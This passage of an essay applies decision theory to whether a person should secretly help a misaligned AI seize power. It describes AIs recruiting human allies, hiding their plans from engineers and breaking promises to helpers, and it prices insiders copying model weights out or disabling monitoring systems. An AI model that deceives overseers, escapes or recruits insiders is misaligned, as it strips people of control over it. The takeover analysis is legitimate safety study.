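Suppose a student decides not to study for an exam because the effort would be wasted whether they are going to pass or fail. The student overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Charlow's *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* gives a version about someone who enjoys smoking. Smoking is better than abstaining whether or not this person will get cancer, but it also raises the chance of cancer.

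The philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed the error in *The Logic of Decision*, in a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". His example, which *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) recounts, is nuclear disarmament. A pacifist might think a country is better off without nuclear weapons whether war comes or peace lasts, so disarming dominates. But if the weapons deter attackers, a country that keeps them is more likely to end up at peace. Jeffrey's remedy was to add the premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". A supporter of disarmament could defend this premise by arguing that nuclear weapons cause about as many accidental wars as they prevent deliberate ones, but that is an empirical claim that the payoffs alone cannot establish.

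Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, reproduce a table that the philosopher Robert Nozick used without any story attached.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Act 2 | 8 | 3 |

Act 1 dominates Act 2. But suppose that Act 1 makes State 2 90% likely, while Act 2 makes State 1 90% likely. Act 1 then has an expected utility of (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 4) = 4.6, and Act 2 has (0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 3) = 7.5. Act 2 is much better because it tends to bring about the state where both acts have higher utility. Helping an AI can go wrong in the same way if life is better when humans stay in charge.

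### The air-raid fatalist

Someone might try to defend the fixed-odds assumption by logic alone, arguing that either the AI will win or it won't. If it will, it would have won anyway, and if it won't, the help was useless, so helping changes nothing.

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, examined an argument of the same form that was popular in London during the wartime bombing. When the siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter, a fatalist tells him that a bomb will either kill him or not. If it will, his precautions won't work, and if it won't, he doesn't need them, so precautions are pointless. People even said that each bomb either "had your number on it" or did not.

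Dummett did not dispute the fatalist's opening "either, or" premise, or the step from "You will survive" to "If you take no precautions, you will survive". But that step works only if "if" has a weak meaning, such as one on which an "if" sentence is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. On that meaning, "If you take no precautions, you will survive" and "If you take no precautions, you will die" are both true of a man who goes to the shelter, because their first half is false. So the first sentence, which the fatalist relies on, cannot show that going to the shelter made no difference.

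Robert Stalnaker, whom Charlow quotes, argued that the fatalist goes wrong in combining the two halves of the argument. If I suppose that I will survive, it may be reasonable to conclude that I need no precautions, but this doesn't follow logically, because the precautions may be the reason I survive. If a conclusion follows logically from each of two possibilities, and one of them must be true, then the conclusion is true. This inference isn't valid when the conclusion is merely reasonable on each supposition. Charlow finds even the separate steps hard to accept, since sensible precautions always have a point, which is to reduce risk.

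"If the AI wins, it would have won without me" has the same flaw, because the AI may win partly thanks to that person's help. The fixed-odds assumption may still be true of a particular person. An office cleaner with no passwords and no access to the machines can correctly say that nothing they do will affect who wins. But this is true because the cleaner lacks access, and it may be false of an engineer in the same office.

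### Adding the effect of helping

Let *p* now be the probability that the AI wins if a person refuses, and let helping raise it to *p* + δ. The expected utilities are

helping: (*p* + δ)*a* + (1 − *p* − δ)*c*

refusing: *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The top line can be rearranged as *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* + δ(*a* − *c*). Subtracting the bottom line gives the expected gain from helping:

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h* + δ(*a* − *c*).

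The first two terms make up the old rule. The last term is the effect of moving a probability of δ from a future where the helper gets *c* to one where the helper gets *a*. It favours helping if the helper would be better off under the AI than under humans, and counts against helping otherwise.

Whether AI rule would be good or bad therefore matters again, although it cancelled out when the odds were fixed. With the engineer's grim payoffs, a helper gets 0 if the AI wins and 60 if it loses, so the last term is −60δ. When *p* is 0.3, helping gains 2 at fixed odds but becomes a loss if δ is 0.04. With the pleasant payoffs, a helper gets 300 if the AI wins and still 60 if it loses, so the last term is +240δ. An engineer who puts *p* at 0.2 would lose 12 by helping at fixed odds, but should help if doing so raises the AI's chances by more than 0.05.

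The assumption matters most when the help is secret and requires no sacrifice, because dominance seemed to settle the question there. The table below is the earlier one for such help, with 100 added to every payoff to remove the negative numbers. This doesn't change any of the comparisons.

| | AI wins | AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Help | *a* = 100 | *c* = 200 |
| Refuse | *b* = 0 | *d* = 200 |

The reward gap is 100 and the penalty gap is zero, so the gain from helping is 100*p* − 100δ. Refusing is better only if δ is larger than *p*.

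Schmidtz and Wright consider dominance reasoning safe if one act still dominates when the states are divided up so that their probabilities don't depend on which act is chosen. Here the states can describe what the engineer's help would achieve.

| | AI wins either way | AI wins only with this help | AI loses either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | *p* | δ | 1 − *p* − δ |
| Help | 100 | 100 | 200 |
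| Refuse | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The philosopher David Lewis called states of this kind dependency hypotheses, because each specifies how the things a person cares about depend on what the person does. Helping no longer dominates, because it gains 100 in the left column but loses 100 in the middle one, where the engineer has brought about the worse world.

For a person with no special access, the middle column hardly matters. If δ is one in a million, helping gains about 10 when *p* is 0.1 and about 90 when *p* is 0.9. For the only person able to switch off a system or let it out, the middle column may matter more than the other two. If *p* is 0.1 and such a person's help would raise it to 0.4, helping loses 20. But helping loses only when δ is larger than *p*, which requires *p* to be below one half because *p* + δ cannot exceed 1. At *p* = 0.9, even a helper who made the AI's victory certain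 would gain 80.

People who can help the AI a lot can usually harm it too, for example by reporting it. In this example, each 0.01 reduction in the AI's chance of winning is worth 2 units to someone who isn't helping. If reporting the AI cut *p* from 0.1 to 0.05, the engineer would gain 10 units, as much as from helping secretly when δ is negligible. This assumes the AI would not punish informers more than others who didn't help.

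δ is hard to estimate for real employees. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. They had enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. If outsiders can get that far, one disloyal insider could presumably do great damage. But an AI that could escape in so many ways might not need an insider's help.

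### From one helper to a thousand

Suppose a thousand people face the same table, and the AI's chance of winning rises evenly from 0.1 if nobody helps to 0.9 if everyone does. Each helper then adds 0.0008 to that chance.

| Share who help | Probability of AI victory | A helper's expected utility | A refuser's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.1 | 190 | 180 |
| Half | 0.5 | 150 | 100 |
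| Almost everybody | 0.9 | 110 | 20 |

In every row the helper does better than the refuser, so each person has a reason to help whatever the others do. Yet each person gets 110 if everyone helps and 180 if everyone refuses. The first person to help gains about 10 but lowers the payoff of each of the other 999 people by 0.16, or about 160 in total. The advantage of helping also grows as more people help, from 10 to 90.

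Small groups behave differently. If five people could move the odds by the same amount, each would add 0.16, which is more than the starting 0.1, so the first to help would lose 6 and nobody has a reason to start. But once one of the five has helped, *p* is 0.26 and the next person gains 10 by joining. A small team with critical access can therefore be stable with its members all loyal or all disloyal, and which it is may depend on whether they trust each other.

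Real groups in AI can shift the odds. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause in AI development would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, asked fellow researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions (Fortune, 2026). Coxon was writing about people who build AI for a salary, not people who conspire with it, but the excuse is the same. Each researcher can be right that AI development would continue without them, even if all of them together could change its course.

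### When many people reason alike

One of the thousand might object that their choice is correlated with the others' choices. If everyone is weighing the same argument with the same payoffs, whatever persuades one person will probably persuade the rest. Decision theorists disagree about whether this should affect what the person does. They usually illustrate the disagreement with Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969.

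In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A player can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed the player's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted the player would take that box alone. The predictor has been right 90% of the time.

Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. But Schmidtz and Wright show that taking one box is worth $900,000 on average, and taking both is worth $101,000, if the averages are calculated using the probability that the million is there given each choice. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle objected that the argument for taking both boxes assumes the contents are independent of the choice, even though a player who takes both is much less likely to find the million.

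Under causal decision theory, the value of an act depends only on its effects. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the player should take both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, the value also depends on what the act is evidence of. Taking only one box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the player should take just that box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

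Nozick's case of Joe supports the causal side. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's disease was genetically linked to a taste for academic work. Joe would like to be an academic but is tempted to choose athletics because that would be evidence that he isn't Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason, since Joe can't change who his father is. The main argument on the evidential side is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrational people.

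The thousand possible helpers resemble the two isolated prisoners in another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who are psychological twins and know that they think alike. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too, though neither causes the other's choice. If all thousand people were such twins, an evidential theorist would compare 110 for helping with 180 for refusing, and refuse. A causal theorist would reply that one person's choice does not affect the other 999, and that helping gains between 10 and 90.

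Both can use the formula 100*p* − 100δ, but they measure δ differently. For the causal theorist, δ is how much one person's help raises the AI's chances, here 0.0008. For the evidential theorist, it is how much higher a person would estimate those chances after learning that they had helped rather than refused. The evidential theorist can have reason to refuse even if the people in the group aren't perfect twins. If refusing suggests that nobody else will help, *p* is 0.1, and the evidential theorist should refuse as long as helping would suggest that more than an eighth of the group will help.

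The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential theorists should take both boxes as well, because the player's beliefs and desires lead to both the choice and the prediction. Someone who already knows their own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from the act itself. Likewise, an engineer who notices that the wager is tempting has already learned that similar people may be tempted, and refusing afterwards doesn't make this any less true. Real engineers also differ in what they fear, what they can access and how much they would mind betraying colleagues. The evidential argument for refusing is therefore weaker in practice than for perfect twins.

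Causal theorists have a different solution. They can accept that a rational person should prepare for Newcomb's problem by becoming someone who takes one box, because that does affect the prediction. The thousand people could prepare similarly by agreeing, before anyone has helped, to punish helpers. When *p* is 0.1, a penalty gap of just over 11 makes refusing the better bet, and if everyone then refuses, each person gets 180. When *p* is 0.9, the gap would have to exceed 900. The threat works well while the AI is weak, but hardly at all once most people expect it to win, because few of them then expect anyone to be left to carry out the punishment.

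### The dilemma in "inevitable"

An AI that needs human helpers isn't certain to win without them, so its victory isn't inevitable in the usual sense that resistance is useless. If it were certain to win without them, it wouldn't need to reward them for helping. In the formula, δ must be zero when *p* is 1, which means that their help can't raise the AI's chance of victory.

Christiano's warnings about human accomplices describe an AI that could still lose. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that an AI working against a company or government could "recruit human allies" and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut the AI down, the public might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power. Allies and confusion would help the AI because a government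 might otherwise stop it.

One reply is that even a side that is certain to win can benefit from help that reduces its losses. An army that is sure to take a city may still pay a guard to open the gate, because it would lose soldiers in a long siege. An AI might likewise reward people who help it capture a data centre undamaged. The AI would then have a reason to reward help, but only from people in a position to give it, and only up to the value of what the help saves, which is less than the value of winning and shrinks as the AI gets stronger.

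Help might also bring the AI's victory sooner. Suppose the engineer has forty years to live, and each year is worth 5 units under human control, 2.5 as a helper under the AI and nothing as a refuser under the AI. Over forty years, these give the 200, 100 and 0 of the example. If the AI is certain to win in ten years, a refuser gets 50, while a helper who brings the victory forward by a year gets (9 × 5) + (31 × 2.5) = 122.5, so the engineer does better by helping. But if the AI would otherwise win in thirty-five years and the engineer's help would bring that forward by ten, a refuser gets 175 and a helper gets 162.5. For a purely selfish engineer, a victory that would come after their death is no different from a defeat, so the case for helping depends on when the AI would win, even if its victory is certain.

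A better reply is that the AI needs some helpers but no particular one. Its victory could then be certain because it would always find people willing to help, and each of them could truthfully say that someone else would have done it. Gibbs reports Christiano's view that the thought "if I don't do this, someone else will" already keeps AI companies going when they recognise problems. This reply avoids the contradiction, since a group's help can be decisive while each member's δ is close to zero. But if helpers are so plentiful, the AI has little reason to offer any one of them much. The prediction is also partly about the people who hear it. If enough of them became convinced that others would refuse, the AI would run short of helpers and its victory would no longer be certain.

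The dilemma is a stronger objection to the word "inevitable" than to the wager, which needs only a high probability that the AI will win. An AI with a 0.9 chance of winning can still benefit from help, and a person with no special access still gains about 90 by helping it in secret.

### What researchers estimate

Some well-known researchers gave figures for AI risk in 2026, though for different events and periods.

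| Person | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover if development continues as fast as possible | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

Christiano gave the three-year figure in a lecture in Toronto in November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. That is close to an AI victory as defined here. It doesn't require anyone to die, though he thought it reasonably likely that many people would. He gave the one-year figure the following week in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), speaking as a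 private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

Neither figure is close to certainty, and both depend on what developers and governments do. Christiano told Patel that the one-year risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. In Toronto he hoped that the three-year risk was below 50% because governments might sharply slow development, though he thought it would remain exceptionally high even then. He gave the numbers to persuade people to slow down, which would make no sense if nothing they did could change the risk.

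Leaving δ aside, the engineer's break-even odds of 0.29 lie between Christiano's two estimates, so helping would be a bad bet on the one-year estimate and a good one on the three-year estimate. The one-year estimate is too low for someone who could still collect a reward after that year, and the three-year estimate is based on the assumption that nobody slows down.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimates a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans. TechSpot quotes his post saying that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers current risks low. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes an extinction estimate of 10–20% to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer. Neither figure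 is a reason to help, because extinction would leave no difference in reward between people who helped and people who didn't.

Even a modest share of such outcomes reduces the gain from helping. If the AI has an even chance of winning and half of its possible victories would kill everyone, the engineer has a 0.25 chance of the reward and a 0.5 chance of the penalty. The gain falls from 30 to (0.25 × 100) − (0.5 × 40) = 5. The size of that share is disputed. A writer at Interconnects thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks seriously. Someone who agreed could ignore the extinction column but would still need a reason to expect an AI takeover.

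Christiano's estimates also cover a takeover by any AI systems. The engineer would be betting on one in particular, and its chance of winning can't be higher than the chance that any of them wins.

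## Several possible victors

The engineer's table has a single column for an AI victory, so it omits the case where one AI gets the help and another wins. Pascal's table likewise has a single column for God's existence, and philosophers have argued for more than two centuries over whether that ruins his argument.

### The many-gods objection

The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied to Pascal in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Pascal meant to recommend Catholicism, but a Muslim could use the same argument to recommend Islam. Paul Saka's *Pascal's Wager about God*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the difficulty in a table with two gods who each reward their own worshippers and punish the other's.

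| | Yahweh exists | Allah exists |
|---|---|---|
| Worship Yahweh | Infinite reward | Infinite punishment |
| Worship Allah | Infinite punishment | Infinite reward |

Each act might bring an infinite gain or an infinite loss. The sum of the two is undefined, so expected utility can't rank the acts.

This does little to help the atheist, because someone who worships neither god has no chance of a reward. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, therefore considers a third god, who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. Sceptics don't have to believe in this god to benefit from it. If the probability that this god exists is above zero, remaining a sceptic also has infinite expected utility, and Pascal's argument no longer favours belief.

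Philosophers have invented many such gods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "Professor's God", who rewards people for staying humbly sceptical when evidence is lacking and punishes those who adopt a religion out of self-interest, including anyone persuaded by Pascal's wager. James Cargile pointed out that there could be a different god for every real number, each of whom prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else.

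### Which gods belong in the table?

Jeff Jordan, a philosopher who has written several defences of Pascal's wager, would shorten the list of possible gods by leaving out those with "no backing of tradition". He thinks people may ignore newly invented gods, just as they ignore the chance that a tossed coin will land on its edge. The argument would then still give an atheist a reason to pick one of the traditional religions, but it wouldn't show which one.

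Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejects this restriction to "genuine" options. His encyclopedia article explains that defenders of Pascal never clearly define the term, and that dismissing a religion because it seems bizarre is hard to distinguish from prejudice. Ignoring unlikely possibilities is also an odd policy for a Pascalian, who argues that an unlikely god matters if the stakes are high enough. Not every tradition favours belief in a god, either. Saka describes a kind of atheistic Buddhism in which people reach nirvana only by clearing their minds of all thoughts, including thoughts of God.

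Other defenders say the wager was at least sound for Pascal's first readers, because those readers took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka replies that educated people in seventeenth-century France knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the pagan religions of Greece and Rome.

Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, also criticises Jordan's appeal to tradition. It would have required the first Christians and Muslims to reject their own religions, which had no tradition behind them yet. Pasternack looks instead for reasons within the wager itself to exclude certain gods:

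- A trickster god hands out rewards on a whim, so nobody can fill in that god's column.
- A god who treats everyone alike gives nobody a reason to bet on that god.
- A god who deceives people about arithmetic would undermine the calculation that led someone to choose that god.
- A god who forbids wagering is one that a person cannot wager on without breaking the rule.

These reasons don't exclude a god who saves only people who wear purple slippers indoors. To exclude such a god, Pasternack relies on Immanuel Kant's more controversial view that practical reasoning presupposes a just universe. He accepts that his answer to the objection is incomplete.

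His point about gods who forbid wagering is less useful than it seems. A calculating person can't sensibly bet on the Professor's God, but that god, if it exists, will punish the person for betting on another. The possibility that it exists therefore still affects the decision.

A third reply is to accept all the gods as possibilities and bet on the most probable. Duncan supports the underlying idea with an example of two lottery tickets. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. The first ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and the second wins if they draw the white one. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet anyone would choose the first. Probabilities must therefore matter even when prizes are infinite, and an invented god can't cancel out a traditional one merely by being possible.

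Duncan still thinks that Pascal's argument fails. He thinks scripture provides some evidence, though extremely weak, for a god who saves only Christians. But a god who rewards sceptics is a little more plausible morally, because rewarding people who respect a lack of evidence seems less unjust than rewarding people who ignore it. He considers both gods so unlikely that nobody could tell which is more likely.

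Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, weigh the stakes as well as the probabilities. They imagine Peter choosing among eight worldviews. He gives atheism a probability of 50%, Islam and Hinduism 3% each, and Christianity 1%. Each of the three religions offers 10 units of happiness a year forever, but wrongly rejecting Islam or Christianity loses him 20 units a year, while wrongly rejecting Hinduism loses him 10. Choosing Islam is then worth 0.03 × (10 + 20) = 0.9 units a year, compared with 0.6 for Hinduism and 0.3 for Christianity. The benefits of atheism end after a hundred years, so they are negligible in the long run. Peter should therefore choose Islam, although he thinks atheism is far more likely to be true.

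### Two AIs instead of one

An ordinary table can represent several AIs in the same way, without infinite numbers. According to the many-victors objection, several parties could win and would treat the same helper differently. For instance, the engineer's 0.6 chance of an AI victory might combine a 0.3 chance for an AI called A and a 0.3 chance for its rival, B. If the engineer copied A's files to an outside machine, A would reward this as before, but B would treat the engineer as an enemy and leave them 50 units worse off than if they had refused. The table shows how much better or worse the engineer would do by helping than by refusing.

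| | A wins | B wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Help A | +100 | −50 | −40 |
| Help B | −50 | +100 | −40 |

Helping A now has an expected gain of (0.3 × 100) − (0.3 × 50) − (0.4 × 40) = 30 − 15 − 16 = −1. With a single possible victor, the gain was 44. Of the 45 units lost, 30 are lost because the engineer has backed the wrong AI half the time, and 15 because of B's hostility. If B ignored A's helpers, helping A would still have an expected gain of 14.

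In general, let *q* be the chance that A wins, *r* the chance that a rival AI wins, and *k* the cost that the rival imposes on A's helpers. The expected gain from helping A is

*qg* − *rk* − (1 − *q* − *r*)*h*.

Adding more AIs makes the bet worse. In the next table, the total chance of an AI victory stays at 0.6, and all the AIs are equally likely to win.

| Number of AIs | Chance for each | Gain if rivals ignore the helper | Gain if rivals impose a cost of 50 |
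|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 14 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | −16 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −6 | −31 |

With six AIs, helping one of them is a bad bet even if the others wouldn't punish the helper. Pasternack called a bet on a god who treats everyone alike "wasted", but when payoffs are finite, the decision table must still include such a victor. Any probability assigned to an AI that would kill everyone might otherwise have gone to one that rewards its helpers.

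A hostile rival also weakens the dominance argument for help that is secret and requires no sacrifice. The engineer might hide such help from human investigators, but B could discover it by searching A's records after defeating A. Helping A would still gain 30 − 15 = 15 on average, but it would no longer be at least as good as not helping regardless of who won.

The engineer could help both AIs. If each gave its reward of 100 but subtracted 50 for the help given to its rival, the engineer would gain 50 whichever won. If the second crime adds nothing to the risk of conviction, the expected gain is (0.6 × 50) − 16 = 14. If it doubles that risk, the engineer can expect to lose 2. The AIs might also demand exclusive loyalty, like the biblical God who forbids the worship of any other. If both withheld the reward from anyone who helped their rival and still subtracted 50, the engineer could expect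 to lose at least 46 by helping both.

All these figures assume that the engineer's help doesn't change who wins. With two AIs, helping A might reduce B's chance of winning rather than the humans' chance. Under the grim payoffs, a helper of A gets 0 if A wins and −150 if B does, so each 0.01 of probability that moves from B to A raises the helper's expected payoff by 1.5 units. A shift of more than about 0.007 would turn the loss of 1 into a gain. If the probability came from a human victory instead, where the helper gets 60, each 0.01 would lower the expected payoff by 0.6 units.

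### Later versions and human victors

The winner might also be a later version of A. Developers replace their models often, and a new version may have different goals from the one the engineer helped. Suppose A's 0.3 chance of winning is split into 0.1 for the present version and 0.2 for a successor that would not reward the engineer. Helping then has an expected gain of 10 − 15 − 16 = −21.

People could also win, using an AI that obeys them. If a government or company seized power this way, the result would belong in the "neither wins" column, because an AI victory as defined here requires a misaligned AI. The engineer's penalty gap of 40 in that column was based on a one-in-five chance of conviction. A government with obedient AI might search everyone's records and convict every helper, which would raise the gap to 200. If such a government accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 chance that neither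 AI wins, the column's contribution to the expected penalty gap rises from 16 to (0.3 × 40) + (0.1 × 200) = 32, and helping A loses 17 on average. But a victorious foreign state might be grateful to someone who had damaged a rival country's AI company.

### Can evidence single out a winner?

The case against the AI wager is weaker than the case against Pascal's in one respect. Cargile's gods are as numerous as the real numbers, and nobody can examine any of them. Far fewer AI systems could plausibly take power, and engineers can test them, read their outputs and look for signs of misbehaviour. In the two-AI example, a little evidence would be enough to change the answer. If the two probabilities still add up to 0.6, helping A becomes the better bet once A's probability is above about 0.31. With A at 0.4 and B at 0.2, helping A gains 14, and with A at 0.5 and B at 0.1 it gains 29.

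Rankings of AI models, the obvious source of such evidence, differ from one another. In late October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 on its index of office work, coding, science and general questions. These two companies held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50.

Less than a month later, Argon was second on Arena, a site where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's models in the top three places, Meta's in fourth, and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd. First and seventh place were only 24 points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. On the standard version of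 that scale, voters would prefer the higher-ranked of the two about 53% of the time. Three of the top 20 models had joined the list that week.

Even a clear leader in these rankings would not necessarily be the likeliest victor. IT之家 notes that Arena measures what users prefer, not absolute ability. The Artificial Analysis index does test ability, but not whether a model has goals of its own, can avoid its developer's monitoring or has access to the computers and money it would need to take power. A very capable model that does what its makers want isn't a candidate. The best model may not even be in use. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first while it was unavailable.

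The eventual winner also might not exist yet. An engineer who considered only today's leading models would make a mistake like the one Pasternack found in Jordan's rule, which would have excluded every religion at its founding. The table needs a column for AIs that nobody has built, and the engineer cannot help any of them individually.

Observing how AI systems behave is also a limited way to identify the likely winner. An AI that plans to take power has a reason to hide its plans, so the systems that engineers catch misbehaving may be the ones that are worst at hiding, and those are probably not the most likely to win.

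Unlike Pascal's gods, an AI could also approach the engineer and make an offer. This would at least show which AI wanted help and what it wanted done. But an AI that is weak or losing needs human helpers most, so an offer may be a sign that the AI is behind. The offer could also be a fake, sent by an employer to test the loyalty of its staff.

### Shared demands and coalitions

If the possible victors all wanted the same thing, the engineer wouldn't need to know which would win. Jackson and Rogers reply similarly to Homer Simpson's worry that worshipping the wrong god might be worse than worshipping none. Many religions ask for the same acts, such as prayer and helping the poor, so a person in the wrong religion would still do much of what the true god wanted. They compare two children invited to a parent's fiftieth wedding anniversary. The child who brings a present that isn't quite right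 is surely better than the one who ignores the invitation and says that the parent doesn't exist.

Some kinds of help would benefit any AI that wanted power. If an engineer disabled a monitoring system that watched both A and B, and either would reward this, the engineer would again have the full 0.6 chance of a reward, and the gain would again be 44. Copying A's files is different because it helps A compete with B. Someone who refuses out of loyalty to an employer is also unlike the child who ignores the party. The refuser has not taken A's side against B, so B might well prefer them to someone who helped A.

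A and B could also join forces. Suppose that each has a 0.2 chance of winning alone and that there is a 0.2 chance of a joint victory, after which they reward anyone who helped either. Helping A would gain 20 + 20 − 10 − 16 = 14. But if they instead agreed to forget all past favours, a joint victory would bring no reward and helping A would lose 6.

### An AI that punishes its own helpers

So far A has always rewarded its helpers. In Roth's short story *Roko's Wager*, an AI does the opposite. Engineers who have heard of Roko's basilisk build the AI for fear that it will torture them if they don't. It needs only a small part of its abilities to keep the world running, and it is desperately bored. It refuses to destroy itself because too many innocent people depend on it. Instead it takes revenge on the people who helped create it and leaves its opponents alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of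 Philosophy mentions a religious counterpart, Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

The mere possibility of such an AI doesn't defeat the wager. In the table with a single AI and a 0.6 chance of victory, let *s* be the chance that a victorious AI makes its helpers 100 units worse off than refusers instead of 100 better off. The expected gain from helping is 0.6 × (100 − 200*s*) − 16 = 44 − 120*s*, so helping remains the better bet unless *s* is above about 0.37. Such a high value is hard to justify. Roth's AI has to suffer, blame somebody for its existence and care about revenge. Its victims also created it, whereas the engineer would be helping an AI that already existed.

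Distrust is a more ordinary motive for treating helpers badly. The engineer would have betrayed an employer for a reward, and the AI might conclude that the engineer could betray it too. If a victorious AI has a one-in-five chance of leaving its helpers 50 units worse off than refusers for this reason, the average reward gap falls from 100 to (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 50) = 70. The engineer would then gain 26 by helping if there were only one possible victor, but would lose 10 by helping A if A and B were equally likely to win.

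## Whether a promise of reward can be believed

The engineer takes the risk first, and the AI rewards the engineer only after it has won and no longer needs help. Let *t* be the chance that a victorious AI keeps its promise, and suppose a cheated helper fares the same as someone who refused to help. The expected reward gap then falls from 100 to 100*t*, and the break-even odds rise to 40/(100*t* + 40). The last two columns give the engineer's expected gain when the total chance of an AI victory is 0.6. In the two-AI case, the rivals are equally likely to win, and the winner ignores the loser's helpers.

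| Chance that the AI pays | Break-even odds | Gain with one possible victor | Gain with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 44 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 14 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | −1 | −8.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | −10 | −13 |

Helping is worthwhile if *t* is above about 0.27 with one possible victor, or about 0.53 with two. The engineer can therefore tolerate a good deal of doubt about the payment but needs some reason to expect it.

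### The last round of the game

People often keep promises because they want to deal with each other again. Suppose each favour from the engineer is worth 5 units to the AI, each reward the AI gives in return uses up 1 unit, and the engineer stops helping if the AI breaks a promise. Breaking a promise then saves the AI 1 unit but loses it the next favour. Even an AI without scruples should keep its promise if the chance that it will need another favour is above one in five, but after a lasting victory that chance is close to zero.

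Game theorists study such situations with the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two suspects each face two years in prison. Informing on the other takes one year off a suspect's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. Each does better by informing ("defecting"), whatever the other does. But if both inform, they serve three years each, and if both stay silent ("cooperate"), they serve two. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish a defection in the next round, so cooperating can be the better choice. But if both know that the tenth round is the last, neither can punish a defection in that round.

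The problem can spread back from the last favour to earlier ones. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a game in which players can give up some of their own payoff to help others. In the last round, helping brings no later benefit, so a selfish player refuses. Nothing a player does in the second-to-last round can change this, so a selfish player refuses then too, and so on back to the first round. Likewise, an engineer who expects no reward for the final favour won't do it, which leaves the AI no reason to reward the favour before it.

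This argument requires a known last round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that cooperation can be rational if players don't know when the game will end and think it will probably continue. Ordinary life is usually like this, because people can rarely be sure that they will never meet again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the end is sometimes obvious, as when one side becomes so strong that the other has no realistic chance to retaliate. An AI victory would be such a case, although the game might continue for a few rounds if the AI still relied on people to run its power stations.

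### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a deal in which humanity lets an AI grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and gets a large share of the universe's resources in return. They expect the AI to agree and then break the deal.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that humans sometimes keep promises even when they have nothing to gain. The usual explanation is that a good reputation helped our ancestors. Natural selection could not easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI during training, would produce the same dislike. Even if developers trained an AI to value keeping deals, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the mature version of that value to be strange and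 of little use to people, much as the human taste for ice cream does little for reproduction.

Nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so one without honour would have no practical reason to give up even a small part of its resources to keep a promise.

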